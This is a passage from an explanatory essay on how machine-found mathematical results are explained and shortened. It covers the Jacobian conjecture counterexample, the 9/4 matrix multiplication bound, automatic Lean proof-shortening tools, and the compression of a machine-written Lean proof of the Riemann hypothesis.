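When a isn't zero, b and c can be anything. The second equation then gives d = (1 − bc)/a, and the first gives e = (1 + abd − b²c)/a². When a = 0, the equations become b²c = 1 and bc = 1, whose only solution is b = c = 1, and d and e can be anything. So each value of a has a plane of solutions.

These planes still have to fit together without a break at a = 0. Tao achieves this with new coordinates y and z, defined by

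b = 1 + ay and c = 1 − (3/2)ay + a²z.

With this choice both divisions come out exactly. For example,

d = y/2 − az + (3/2)ay² − a²yz,

and e is also a polynomial in a, y and z. The number 3/2 is the only one that makes the division by a² work. In the other direction, y = 2bd − ae, and a longer polynomial formula recovers z. The set of solutions is therefore ordinary three-dimensional space, with coordinates a, y and z. The outputs are three-dimensional too, because one of the four coefficients of the cubic is always 1. Writing the other three in terms of a, y and z gives Alpöge's map, up to the order of the outputs and some constant factors.

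The three colliding points now have a meaning. Their common image stands for the cubic

s²t − t³/4 = t(s − t/2)(s + t/2),

and each point corresponds to one choice of L. Choosing t gives a = 0, which is the first coordinate of the first point. The other two factors, once scaled so that the resultant is 1, give a = 1 and a = −1. A reader who knows this can produce further collisions at will by picking another cubic and factoring it.

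### What the explanation added

Tao's post is many times longer than the formula, so it is worse by description length, but it leaves readers with fewer things to accept without a reason. The 1,329 coefficients vanish because the map is invertible near every point, which follows from the fact that L and Q never share a root. Readers can see this without expanding the determinant.

Up to changes of variable, Tao could have imposed three kinds of linear equation on the cubics, and only one of them gives ordinary space. He verified this by the algebra above but wrote that he had no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for it.

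In August, van Dobben de Bruyn (2026) explained the counterexample by proving, in *Divisors in projective bundles over the projective line whose complement is affine*, a general criterion for when removing surfaces from a certain kind of curved space leaves ordinary space. Here, the criterion concerns the curve formed by the perfect cubes (αs + βt)³. The linear equation defines a plane, and the construction works exactly when that plane is tangent to the curve but not in the closest possible contact with it. In Tao's example, the coefficient of s²t in a perfect cube is 3α²β, and the squared factor shows that the plane meets this condition. The criterion also shows why the other two kinds of equation fail, which van Dobben de Bruyn says many online explanations did not address.

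He used no AI for this work, but he credits the first geometric account to a comment that Andy Jiang posted one day after the announcement. Jiang had found that account with AI. Tao discussed the problem with a chatbot and had it confirm some of his calculations, so machines contributed to the explanation as well as the discovery.

David Speyer gave a different explanation on 23 July, which Gao (2026) develops in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*. Any point outside a parabola lies on two of its tangent lines. Consider the map that takes a tangent line and a position along it to the corresponding point of the plane. It sends two inputs to each such point. Alpöge's example comes from a curve with three tangents through a typical point. The determinant of this tangent map is zero wherever a line touches the curve, so the map isn't yet a counterexample.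 A change of variables cancels the factor that causes these zeros, and inputs that would have merged on the curve go to infinity instead.

This picture led to new mathematics. Gao extended the tangent construction to higher dimensions and proved that several of the resulting maps are not earlier examples with idle variables added. A. Gallagher had already found an infinite family of three-variable counterexamples on 20 July, including one for every whole number d ≥ 3 that sends d inputs to a typical output. The explanations therefore meet the standard of predicting new cases, which the bare formula could not. They haven't settled the two-variable case.

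### Explaining the formula itself

Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, in *Jacobian Conjecture*, tried to explain the formula without the geometry behind it. They started from a known symmetry, in which replacing (x, y, z) with (λx, y/λ, z/λ²) multiplies each output by a power of λ. They added two conditions. Each output contains z at most to the first power, and one of its terms of highest degree is x³z times some power of y. They proved that these conditions allow only the monomials, or products of variables, that appear in the map, 16 in total across its three outputs. They left open why the monomials have the coefficients they do.

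The condition on the highest terms looks as if someone took it from the answer, so this account describes the counterexample more than it explains it. Tao's construction gives a deeper explanation of both the symmetry, which comes from scaling s and t by different amounts, and the coefficients, which result from the multiplication.

Still, the symmetry makes the map much less surprising. The determinant of any map built from these 16 monomials can contain only products of xy and x²z, and at most 18 such terms besides the constant have a low enough degree to occur. The 16 coefficients therefore have to satisfy at most 18 conditions, not 1,329. A search that began with the right symmetry would have had a fairly small space to explore, but this explanation doesn't establish whether Claude's search began that way.

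### A faster way to multiply matrices

OpenAI's matrix multiplication result of October 2026 posed a different problem, because it came with an argument that relied on a difficult abstract theory.

The school method for multiplying two n × n matrices takes about n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applied repeatedly to blocks of a large matrix, his method needs about n^2.81 operations. The exponent of matrix multiplication, ω, is the smallest power of n that any method can approach. By 2024 researchers had lowered the upper bound on ω to about 2.371. On 2 October OpenAI released a machine-generated proof that ω is at most 9/4, as Maier (2026) recounts in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*.

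The proof uses an efficient way to multiply polynomials. The product of two polynomials with *a* coefficients each has 2*a* − 1 coefficients, and one can find them with 2*a* − 1 multiplications by evaluating both polynomials at 2*a* − 1 points, multiplying the values and interpolating. OpenAI's model found a way to pack many matrix products into polynomial products. But the packed products share some of their data, and earlier methods lost much of the benefit when separating such products.

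In *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent*, Li (2026) argues that the central idea in OpenAI's work is a way to avoid this loss, and he states it as a single reusable lemma. To show the lemma's strength, he applies it to a construction that Strassen analysed in 1987. Strassen's method gave a bound of 2.479. Applying the lemma once gives 2.322, which is better than every bound published before OpenAI's results.

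*Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, 2026) does without the abstract theory. It defines a quantity *P*(*a*, *b*) that measures how much matrix multiplication one can extract from multiplying a polynomial with *a* coefficients by one with *b* coefficients. This quantity is symmetric in *a* and *b*, is concave in *b* (its graph bends downwards), and satisfies *P*(*a*, 4*a* − 1) ≥ 3*P*(*a*, *a*).

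These properties set a minimum growth rate for P. Suppose that P(a, a) grows like aᵏ. By symmetry, each argument contributes half of the growth, so near b = a, raising b by 1 percent raises P by about k/2 percent. A concave curve lies below its tangent, so quadrupling b from a to 4a multiplies P by at most 1 + 3k/2. By the third property, this factor is at least 3, so k is at least 4/3. Polynomial multiplication takes little computation, which gives an upper bound, P(a, a) ≤ (2a − 1)^(3/ω). For large a, both bounds can hold only if 4/3 ≤ 3/ω, which means ω ≤ 9/4.

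This is a sketch, but Doğan and colleagues derive the bound from the properties in only about a page. The properties require separate proofs, and the whole argument has a Lean formalization.

The original proof showed that fast algorithms exist without constructing one. Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, built one explicitly, starting from a trick that he generalized from OpenAI's paper. To multiply a polynomial A by each of P₁, P₂, …, P₍c+1₎ using c multiplications instead of c + 1, one multiplies A by the c differences P₁ − zP₂, P₂ − zP₃ and so on. Shifting the results and adding them cancels the middle terms and leaves AP₁ − zᶜAP₍c+1₎. When c is large enough, the two parts don't overlap, so one can read off AP₁ and work back to all the other products. The gap between the two parts also has room for a piece of one more product, which makes c + 2 outputs from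 c multiplications. Pass obtains his algorithm by repeating and combining this step. It is impractical because the constant factors are enormous. Shpilka (2026), in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*, also gave an explicit version.

The new proofs are clearer because they need less background, isolate the main idea and, in two cases, produce an algorithm. It is less clear that they are shorter. Doğan and colleagues say that several of them simplify the original but don't compare lengths. Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam (2026), in *Multiplying matrices via polynomials*, take at least 40 pages, partly because they prove more. They extend the bound to every number system with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, and they treat rectangular matrices. They also list the proof's ingredients and the rules for combining them,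 and show that no combination can get below 9/4, a kind of limit that is hard to prove without first breaking the argument into parts.

Both cases are favourable. The problems were famous, and specialists dropped other work within days or weeks to study the answers. The Jacobian map fitted on a few lines, and the matrix proof used objects that experts had studied since the 1980s. OpenAI's later proof that no method can beat 9/4 may be a harder test. The proof is 111 pages long and depends on other new manuscripts, and at the end of November Maier knew of no specialist who had publicly assessed it.

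## Programs that shorten proofs automatically

Few machine-made proofs will get the attention that specialists gave to the Jacobian map, so researchers have written programs that shorten proofs without a mathematician's help. A checker like Lean can confirm that the shortened proof still proves the same statement, which means nobody has to trust the program that shortened it.

### Deleting what a proof does not use

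The simplest programs remove steps that do nothing. A Lean proof consists largely of tactics, which are commands that run a small program to simplify or finish the current goal. Lean's linter, a tool that looks for suspicious code, can flag tactics that leave the goal unchanged. *ProofOptimizer* (Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) used it to remove such tactics from two sets of machine-written proofs, which reduced the average length by less than a tenth in each set. The average fell from 334 to 302 tokens (words, numbers and symbols) on 194 proofs from miniF2F, a collection of school-level competition problems, and from 1,468 to 1,359 on 75 proofs from PutnamBench, which draws on a competition for undergraduates.

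Certificates from SAT solvers contain a different kind of waste, which is facts that the proof doesn't need. A solver derives facts one after another until two of them contradict each other, and many of the earlier facts play no part in that contradiction. Suppose a problem requires that A or B is true, that B implies A, that A implies C, and that A implies not-C. The first two conditions give A, and the last two give not-A, which contradicts it. The solver may also have derived a hundred facts about D and E before reaching this point. A trimming program starts from the contradiction, marks the facts that produced it, then marks the facts that produced those, and so on back to the original conditions. It then deletes everything it hasn't marked.

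Trimming can also show which of the original conditions cause the contradiction, and this is sometimes informative. But the trimmed proof still follows the same steps the solver took, so trimming would not turn the discrepancy certificate into an explanation.

### Turning repeated patterns into lemmas

Lemmas can save far more than deletion, and a program can look for them by searching for reasoning that occurs more than once.

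*Generating Theorems by Generating Proof Structures (Extended Version)* (2026) tests the idea that a formula is a valuable lemma if its proof helps compress a large set of other proofs. The method treats each proof as a tree, with the theorem at the root and the facts behind it on the branches. A program stores each repeated subtree once and points to it from every place it occurs. Every set of trees has exactly one smallest form of this kind, and a computer can find it efficiently. The program then works out the most general formula that each shared subtree proves, discards duplicates and special cases, and gives the best candidates to a theorem prover as extra axioms.

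This method finds only subtrees that match exactly, but a mathematician's lemma often covers arguments that are merely similar. *Proof-Refactor* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to look for such lemmas. One model picks out meaningful fragments of a Lean proof, and a tool turns each fragment into a separate theorem. The first model then proposes more general statements, and a second model proves them and rewrites the original proof to cite them.

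The main example is a 1968 Putnam problem. It asks for a proof that, for any sequence K₁, K₂, … of compact sets of rational numbers, some compact set of rationals is contained in none of them. The proof chooses, for each n, a rational point outside Kₙ and within 1/(n + 1) of 0. These points together with 0 form a compact set that is contained in none of the Kₙ. The machine-written proof took 86 lines, many of which proved compactness directly from the definition. An ordinary coding agent moved that passage into a lemma about this particular kind of sequence, leaving 84 lines. Proof-Refactor instead proved that, in any metric space, a sequence whose nth term lies within 1/(n + 1) of a point converges to that point. It could then cite a library theorem that a convergent sequence together with its limit is compact. The resulting proof had 52 lines, and the new lemma could be used in other proofs.

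It is less certain whether machine-made lemmas get reused. An earlier system, LEGO-Prover, built a library of lemmas as it solved problems. According to *DreamProver* (2026), a later analysis found no clear evidence that LEGO-Prover reused these lemmas effectively, or that they improved its results when computing budgets were equal. The DreamProver system tries to do better by merging and pruning its lemmas between problems.

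### Training a model to rewrite proofs

The most ambitious programs rewrite the whole proof. Earlier systems such as ImProver did this with general-purpose language models, which could shorten proofs written by people but did poorly on the very long proofs that machine provers produce. Gu and colleagues therefore trained a fairly small model, with seven billion weights, specifically to shorten proofs.

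They measure a proof's length in Lean tokens. The count ignores comments and line breaks, and a long name counts the same as a short one, so the model can't lower the count by shortening helpful names.

There was no large collection of matching long and short proofs to learn from, so Gu and colleagues let the model create its own. They first broke solutions of existing problems into 518,000 small theorems, dropped the trivial ones, and had a machine prover write proofs for 145,000 of the rest. They then trained the model in two ways:

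- In expert iteration, the model writes four new versions of each proof, and Lean rejects the invalid ones. The shortest valid version becomes a training example if it is at least 20 percent shorter than the proof it replaces. The next round starts from the shortened proofs.
- In reinforcement learning, each attempt earns a reward equal to the fraction by which it shortens the proof, or zero if it is invalid or longer. Training makes attempts that beat the average of a group of eight more likely.

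With a single attempt, the model trained by reinforcement learning shortened miniF2F proofs by 64 percent on average, compared with 49 percent for the model trained by expert iteration. But its attempts became too similar, so with the best of 32 attempts, expert iteration was slightly ahead on miniF2F and clearly ahead on PutnamBench (26 percent versus 21 percent).

Variety matters because the full system shortens each proof repeatedly. It samples 64 versions of a proof, keeps the shortest one that Lean accepts, and starts again from that one. After six rounds, it runs two more with 1,024 samples each, for a total of 2,432 versions per proof. The system is itself a machine search that selects proofs by length. Gu and colleagues also used another model to repair the failed attempts, but this helped less than drawing more samples, because the repaired proofs were often longer than the originals.

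Gu and colleagues report these results, where the last row covers four proofs that ByteDance's Seed-Prover wrote for the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad:

| Proofs | Average tokens before | Average tokens after | Average reduction per proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| miniF2F | 334 | 75 | 87% |
| PutnamBench | 1,468 | 811 | 57% |
| Olympiad 2025 | 22,665 | 11,737 | 50% |

The average percentages slightly overstate how much text the method removes, because short proofs shrink most and each proof counts equally. The method removed about 45 percent of all the text in the PutnamBench proofs. The Olympiad proofs also needed about ten times as many samples, and they are still long. Seed-Prover's proof of the first problem had 4,357 lines, 16 times the length of the same argument in ordinary mathematical prose, and the method removed only 44 percent of its tokens.

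In *Lean Refactor*, Lu, Kong and colleagues (2026) have since achieved larger reductions without training the model that does the rewriting. They gave a general-purpose model a searchable collection of 9,237 rewriting strategies, such as when to replace a chain of steps with one library theorem. It shortened the same PutnamBench proofs by 70 percent. On human-written proofs from four research projects, the reduction was only 20 to 34 percent. This suggests that much of what these programs remove is clutter that a human author would have left out. Lu and colleagues also suggest that research proofs are harder to rewrite because they depend on many other definitions and lemmas.

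### Simpler proofs in optimization

In one branch of mathematics, a program can simplify a proof without handling any text. Thomsen, Upadhyaya and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Simple Proofs for First-Order Optimization*, study guarantees for methods that minimize a function f, such as gradient descent. A typical guarantee says that one step from x₀ to x₁ reduces the distance to the minimum value f* at least by a factor ρ:

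f(x₁) − f* ≤ ρ (f(x₀) − f*).

Many such guarantees have a proof of the form

ρ (f(x₀) − f*) − (f(x₁) − f*) = λ₁H₁ + λ₂H₂ + … + R.

Each H is an expression known never to be negative for the functions in question, each multiplier λ is zero or positive, and R is a sum of squares. The right side therefore can't be negative, which proves the guarantee. A standard numerical program can find suitable multipliers, but many choices work, and the program tends to return one in which most of the λ's are positive, so a person has to make sense of all of those terms.

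Thomsen and colleagues run a second search for a proof of the same guarantee with fewer terms. One step of gradient descent involves only six basic inequalities, so the program can try every combination, and it finds that three are enough. The number of combinations grows exponentially, so for larger problems the program instead minimizes a weighted sum of the multipliers, raises the weights of those that came out small relative to their usual range, and solves again. After a few rounds, many of the small multipliers reach zero and their inequalities drop out of the proof.

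A simpler proof may prove a slightly weaker result. For a faster relative of gradient descent, the best guarantee after three steps is thought to be L/15, where L measures how sharply the function can curve. Thomsen and colleagues let the program prove L/13 instead, because the weaker guarantee may have a simpler proof. This is lossy compression of the theorem itself, with the loss visible in the weaker bound.

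The program can also search for intermediate lemmas. For the proximal point method, it recovered a Lyapunov function, a quantity that never increases from one step to the next. Specialists often look for such functions because they reduce a claim about many steps to a claim about one. This function led to a considerably simpler proof of a known bound, and a similar one for an accelerated version of the method led to a proof of a bound that had only been conjectured. Thomsen and colleagues describe all this as preparatory work for the person who writes the final proof.

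### Whether shorter proofs are clearer

One of the published examples from ProofOptimizer concerns three equations,

3a + b + c = −3, a + 3b + c = 9, a + b + 3c = 19,

and the claim that abc = −56. The original proof has 214 tokens and reads like a pupil's solution. It subtracts the first equation from each of the others to get b = a + 6 and c = a + 11. It substitutes these into the first equation to get a = −4, concludes that b = 2 and c = 7, and multiplies. The shortened proof has 11 tokens:

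```
have : a = -4 := by linarith
subst_vars
nlinarith
```

The first line calls `linarith`, a tactic that combines linear equations and inequalities. It succeeds because four times the first equation minus the other two gives 10a = −40. The second line replaces a with −4. The third calls `nlinarith`, which also multiplies known facts together and looks for a combination that yields the goal. The new proof is about 95 percent shorter, but the numbers 2 and 7 never appear in it, so a reader who wants to know where −56 comes from has to solve the rest of the problem alone.

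Another example went better. It is a proof that 22/7 − π equals the integral of x⁴(1 − x)⁴/(1 + x²) from 0 to 1, and it shrank from 1,097 tokens to 76. The short version keeps the one step that matters, which rewrites the fraction as

x⁶ − 4x⁵ + 5x⁴ − 4x² + 4 − 4/(1 + x²),

and leaves the routine integration to Lean. The last term gives π and the others add up to 22/7. A textbook would highlight the same step. The length measure rewarded both rewrites, although only the second kept the explanation.

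A short proof can still take a computer a lot of work to check, and checking time can show some of that work. Most of ProofOptimizer's proofs check faster than the originals, but a few are much slower, usually because a brute-force tactic replaced a quicker argument. When Lu and colleagues aimed only for short proofs, the average checking time on miniF2F roughly doubled because a few proofs became many times slower. Newer systems take checking time into account. *Verified Proof Refactoring with Codex and Qwen* (2026), from November, tries to improve length, checking time and compatibility with different versions of Lean. A computer can easily measure all three, but they don't measure how clear a proof is.

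Powerful tactics aren't always bad for readers, however. In a talk, *Proofs and the tools they use* (Macbeth, 2025), the mathematician Heather Macbeth compared AI-written Lean proofs with her own versions. She found the machine proofs full of irrelevant steps, partly because the models didn't make full use of what their tactics could do. She expected that AI systems could learn to trim these steps, but pointed out that a statement would still have many possible proofs, some easier to understand than others. Macbeth prefers proofs with few steps, each of which calls a standard algorithm "with a precise scope", even if the computation is heavy. In one example, the task is to find integer solutions of an equation in x and y. She shows that y² is at most 517, so y lies between −22 and 22, and then has the computer try every case.

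By that standard, the first line of the algebra proof is acceptable, since a reader who knows what `linarith` does can see why it should work. The last line is worse, even though both tactics add the same amount to a token count, because `nlinarith` uses heuristics to choose which facts to multiply, and it is hard to predict when it will succeed.

In *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026), the mathematician David Bessis makes the deeper objection that AI-written Lean proofs lack abstractions other mathematicians can build on. One of his own best theorems was easy to prove once he had found the right definitions, which was the hard part, and others later built on those definitions more than on the theorem. In his view, the company Math Inc's 200,000-line formal proof of Maryna Viazovska's results offers other mathematicians nothing they can readily build on. He expects formal mathematics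 to split into a library that people understand and a mass of results known only to be correct. In a LessWrong discussion of Bessis's piece, one reader replied that this might not last, because more capable AI could also rewrite the results for people.

Current shortening programs mostly don't attempt what Bessis asks for. ProofOptimizer scores one proof at a time, so a new definition helps the score only if it makes that proof shorter overall, even if it would simplify a hundred others. Proof-Refactor comes closer because it looks for general lemmas, but its best example succeeds by connecting the proof to concepts people had already put in the library.

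AI systems may also make less use of existing theorems than people do. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, had three language models prove all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements* in ordinary language. Each proof could cite Euclid's definitions, his basic assumptions and any earlier proposition. About 40 percent of the citations in the AI proofs went to definitions and basic assumptions, against 13 percent in Thomas Heath's English translation of the *Elements*. All three models wrote longer proofs on average than those in Heath's translation, and telling one of them to prefer established propositions made almost no difference.

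Some of this gap arises because the AI proofs often followed the same route as Heath's but spelled out assumptions that Heath leaves unstated. Yet even when the models cited propositions, they tended to choose earlier ones. For one proposition about ratios, Heath's proof cites three previous results, while an AI proof goes back to the definition of proportion and shares no citations with Heath's. Li and colleagues suspect that such proofs are harder to read, but they didn't test this, and they didn't study Lean proofs. If Lean proofs show the same pattern, a shortening program could help by replacing rebuilt arguments with citations.

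There is little evidence from human readers. The *ProofOptimizer* website calls the shortened proofs more readable but reports no test with readers. Fu and colleagues used an AI judge to score proofs for structure, readability and other qualities, and Proof-Refactor's versions scored higher on average than the ordinary coding agent's. People then reviewed 28 of the problems using the same criteria and chose the same version as the judge in 75 percent of cases, which is better than chance, but the sample is small. In a separate comparison with the original proofs, Fu and colleagues report that Proof-Refactor's average score was higher, although its version was rated worse on 52 percent of the problems and better on 39 percent.

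The reviewers also judged the proofs' quality but did not try to use them. An audit depends on whether people can find a planted error, explain the main idea or adapt the argument to a similar problem, and whether they do this better with the short version than with the long one. Letovsky and Soloway learned more about programmers by watching them change a program than they could have by asking them whether it looked readable.

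## Shrinking the machine-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis

In November 2026, four months after his Jacobian counterexample, Levent Alpöge released a machine-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis. It was about 4,000 times as long as Seed-Prover's 4,357-line Olympiad proof. Within five days, colleagues at Anthropic had rewritten it in under half a million lines.

The machine-written proof settles the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. The hypothesis is that the zeta function ζ(s) from the prime number theorem is zero only at the negative even numbers, called the trivial zeros, and at points where the real part of s is exactly 1/2. According to Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, the hypothesis puts the tightest possible limit on how irregular the primes can be, and thousands of published results assume it.

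### A proof without a paper

On 20 November Alpöge published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with Claude. It also covers the Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that govern the primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. He released only Lean code, which ran to 17,507,967 lines by Dehaye's count (*News from the front lines of AI disruption*, 2026). The code filled 175,187 files and contained about 819,000 theorems and lemmas, with almost no comments.

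Alpöge said that a prose version drafted with Claude had passed 250,000 pages, too many to publish. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that he called that figure a joke three days later. The draft had about 60,000 pages, and Alpöge guessed that most of it would turn out to be unnecessary. The original length is therefore a poor guide to how long a proof of the theorem needs to be.

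### Four checks in a day

By 21 November volunteers had tested the proof against four criteria that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had set out on 12 November in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The results appear in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026):

1. The formal statement is the right one. It comes from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where specialists had already examined it.
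2. The code compiles. Dozens of people built it and got the same exported proof.
3. The code proves that statement. Two independent tools compared the final theorem with a separate file that contains only Mathlib's version.
4. The proof is valid. Lean's kernel and several independently written checkers accepted it.

The communities declared "full confidence" in the result. The exported proof is 61.6 gigabytes, nearly five times the size of the 2014 discrepancy certificate (Sutherland, 2026, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). One of the checkers, con-leche, checked it in just over three minutes on a large computer.

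The usual argument for trusting Lean also has a gap, because several kernels might share a bug. Joachim Breitner began the project that led to con-leche in July, after AI models had become good at finding such bugs (Breitner, 2026, *Riemann con leche*). Con-leche narrows the gap because it comes with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that it cannot accept a false theorem. People still have to trust set theory and the computer that runs the checker, but they no longer have to trust that the checker's programmer made no mistake.

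### From 17.5 million lines to 76,000

The volunteers began shortening the proof at once. One project, rh-trim, removed everything the final theorem didn't use, directly or indirectly. According to Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, an article from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, this saved at most about 8 percent, and the trimmed version never compiled. A larger community effort had cut about a fifth by 26 November.

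Luke Sernau, a researcher at Anthropic, had already released a far shorter rewrite on 25 November, made with colleagues and Claude. It comes in a readable edition, with documentation and a guide to its structure, and a compact edition, meant only to be short. Claude wrote all the code and documentation, while Sernau and his colleagues gave direction and suggestions.

Published line counts differ because some include comments and blank lines and others don't:

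| Version | Date of count | Lines of code only | All lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 November | about 15 million | 17,507,967 |
| Trimmed by volunteers | 26 November | not reported | 13,737,791 |
| Readable edition | 25 November | about 300,000 | 477,927 |
| Compact edition | 25 November | about 76,000 | about 113,000 |

The figure of 15 million is Sernau's own and probably leaves out blank lines, since the original had hardly any comments to exclude. The published ratios also use different baselines. Dehaye calls the readable edition 29 times shorter, which is correct relative to the trimmed version, but it is 37 times shorter than the original. Jay reports a cut of 99.56 percent for the compact edition, but this compares all lines of the original with only the code lines of the compact edition. Counting all lines in both gives a cut of 99.4 percent, or a factor of about 155.

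The compact edition leaves the text of the five final theorem statements unchanged, and six kernels accepted it on 26 November (Rubinstein, 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). Building the original took 21 hours on a powerful rented machine, while an ordinary 12-core computer can build the compact edition in an hour or two.

### Why rewriting worked where deletion failed

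Only 6.6 percent of the original proof is the final argument. Nearly all the rest builds tools for that argument, including whole theories Mathlib didn't yet contain. A deletion program has to keep a tool if anything cites it, even when a much simpler one would work.

Suppose one file defines a sum with arbitrary weights, a second proves a bound on that sum in 200 lines, and a third uses the bound only when every weight is 1. Each file depends on the one before, so no code is unused. But if someone sets every weight to 1 throughout, the bound may take only two lines to prove.

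Sernau's method uses savings of this kind. He told readers he couldn't reveal much about it, but Jay quotes his outline. He unfolded the definitions to get one long, flat proof, looked for simplifications in it, and folded the result back into definitions and lemmas. This let him simplify across the boundaries between files. The first step resembles Gentzen's cut elimination, which also makes a proof longer by spelling out its lemmas. The savings come from folding the argument up differently afterwards.

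Unfolding wasn't enough for some parts, which needed entirely new arguments. Sernau's example is the material related to Vandiver's conjecture, an old question about number systems built from roots of unity. The rewrite does without that material. He hasn't published a breakdown, so nobody outside the team can tell how much of the reduction came from new mathematics and how much from removing detours. The difference matters for other machine-made proofs because detours are common, but a new argument that shortens the proof may not exist.

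### The plateau

The volunteers adopted the readable edition and kept working. By the morning of 27 November they had merged more than 2,000 further changes, but the total had risen slightly, to 480,238 lines. The number of definitions and theorems on which the final result depends had fallen by only 1.5 percent. Dehaye, who once worked on the zeta function, thought the search was stuck in a "local minimum", where only a larger change would help. He proposed one based on the Giambelli identity, a formula, but conceded that it would not shorten the proof on its own.

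Two days is a short time from which to infer a limit. The readable edition isn't meant to be as short as possible, and the compact edition has only a quarter as much code. Even 76,000 lines may not be the minimum. One reader who had been attempting a short version with a single GPT-6.2 Sol agent said that about 70 percent of the proof was done in 35,000 lines. At that rate the whole proof would take 50,000, although the missing part may be the hardest.

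### What a person can check

According to the shorter edition's instructions, anyone who wants to trust the result should read the statements and the list of axioms, then build or replay the files. The reading is about twenty lines, and Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* explains all of them clause by clause. In Mathlib's version of the hypothesis, any s with ζ(s) = 0 has real part 1/2, unless s is a negative even number or 1.

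Without the first exception the statement would be false, because ζ(−2) = 0. The second is there because ζ has no value at 1, but every function in Lean must have a value everywhere. Mathlib's construction happens to give ζ(1) the value (γ − log 4π)/2, or about −0.977, where γ is Euler's constant, about 0.577. If that value had been 0, the statement would have been false without the exception, for a reason unrelated to primes. The statements about L-functions have had less scrutiny because they were written for this release. Two of them use a strict inequality to exclude genuine zeros on the line where the real part of s is 0. Writing "at least" instead would have made them false.

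Shortening the proof did not shorten any of this reading, and the rewrite added a small task because it uses a newer version of Mathlib. Artificial Wasteland reports that Sutherland compared the two builds and found differences in some of the underlying definitions, but has not formally checked that the versions are equivalent. The same 32 small theorems about the statement's clauses hold in both versions, which is reassuring but doesn't prove equivalence.

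Compression mattered more for anyone who wanted to know why the theorem holds. At one line per second without a break, the original would take almost seven months to read, and the compact code 21 hours. Understanding the compact code would take much longer. Jay estimated that it corresponds to fewer than 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics by scaling down Alpöge's figure of 250,000 pages for the original. The same method gives about 310 pages with the corrected figure of 60,000. Neither estimate is very reliable, because the compact edition probably packs far more into each line than the original did.

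When the two editions came out, no mathematician had read either from beginning to end, and no paper accompanied them. A single reader would struggle with either because the proof spans so many fields. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador sorted the steps of five Lean proofs by field and found that the Riemann proof draws on the equivalent of 12 fields, more than any of the others. In 29 percent of the cases where one step uses another, the two belong to different fields. These numbers are rough, since Zador is not a mathematician and sorted the steps automatically.

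### The outline and the guides

Readers can get an overview without the code. Bartosz Naskręcki's illustrated atlas, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), maps 14 components of the original argument in four layers and also sums the argument up in three stages. The argument starts from a sum over prime powers. Let Λ(n) be log p if n is a power of a prime p, and 0 otherwise. Then define

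G(y) = Σ Λ(n)(y/n − 1) − y log y + (1 + γ)y,

where the sum runs over all n up to y. The terms after the sum cancel its main trend, so G(y) measures how irregular the primes are.

Each nontrivial zero of ζ adds a wave to G whose height grows like y^σ, where σ is the zero's real part. If every σ is 1/2, G(y) stays within about 0.046√y of log 2π. A zero with a larger real part would eventually produce a much taller wave.

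The first stage of the proof, and the hard one, limits the upward swings. For every small ε, it constructs a combination of sums like G, with positive weights, that stays below x^(1/2 + 9ε) at every x from Y to Y^(3/2), for arbitrarily large values of Y. The second stage uses classical analysis to show that a zero to the right of the line would make the combination exceed this limit. An upper limit is enough because a wave swings up as well as down, and the positive weights stop the wave from cancelling. The third stage uses a symmetry of ζ that pairs each nontrivial zero s with another at 1 − s, so if there are no zeros to the right of the line, there are none to the left either.

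The idea behind the ceiling has a precedent. Sergei Stepanov had proved an analogue of the hypothesis for curves over finite number systems, using polynomials that vanish to high order, meaning that they and many of their derivatives are zero at the same point. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a derivative. According to Maier, Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive suggestion, which was to imitate this vanishing with a chain of about √x theta lifts. A theta lift turns a highly symmetric function on one group into one on another.

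Lean has checked the second and third stages separately, with the ceiling as an explicit assumption. Someone who knows classical analysis can therefore audit the argument from the ceiling to the hypothesis by reading it, and rely on the certificate for the ceiling itself.

Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, wrote a guide for readers of that kind with the help of three AI systems. The first version appeared the day after the announcement, and the second, which has 265 pages, appeared a day later. The guide deduces the Riemann hypothesis from an upper bound on a weighted sum over prime powers and two estimates that it proves from published theorems. It then reduces the upper bound to thirteen numbered hypotheses stated in classical language. It proves none of the thirteen outright, and it indicates what it takes from the Lean code.

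The newest account is shorter but leaves out much the same part of the proof. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) builds on the work of Sernau and Rubinstein to derive the hypothesis from an arithmetic bound on a weighted sum over certain primes. The derivation needs this sum only at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81 and so on. Holtz states that the paper does not derive the bound. By 2 December, mathematicians had a readable account of how the hypothesis follows from the bound, but they still depended on Lean for the bound itself.

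The certificate doesn't guarantee that the guides are accurate. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, in an October paper about OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result, showed that the Lean proof did not correspond to the written one. An explanation of the Riemann proof could likewise contain an error that isn't in the code, and only a careful reader would find it.

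### Certified before anyone could explain it

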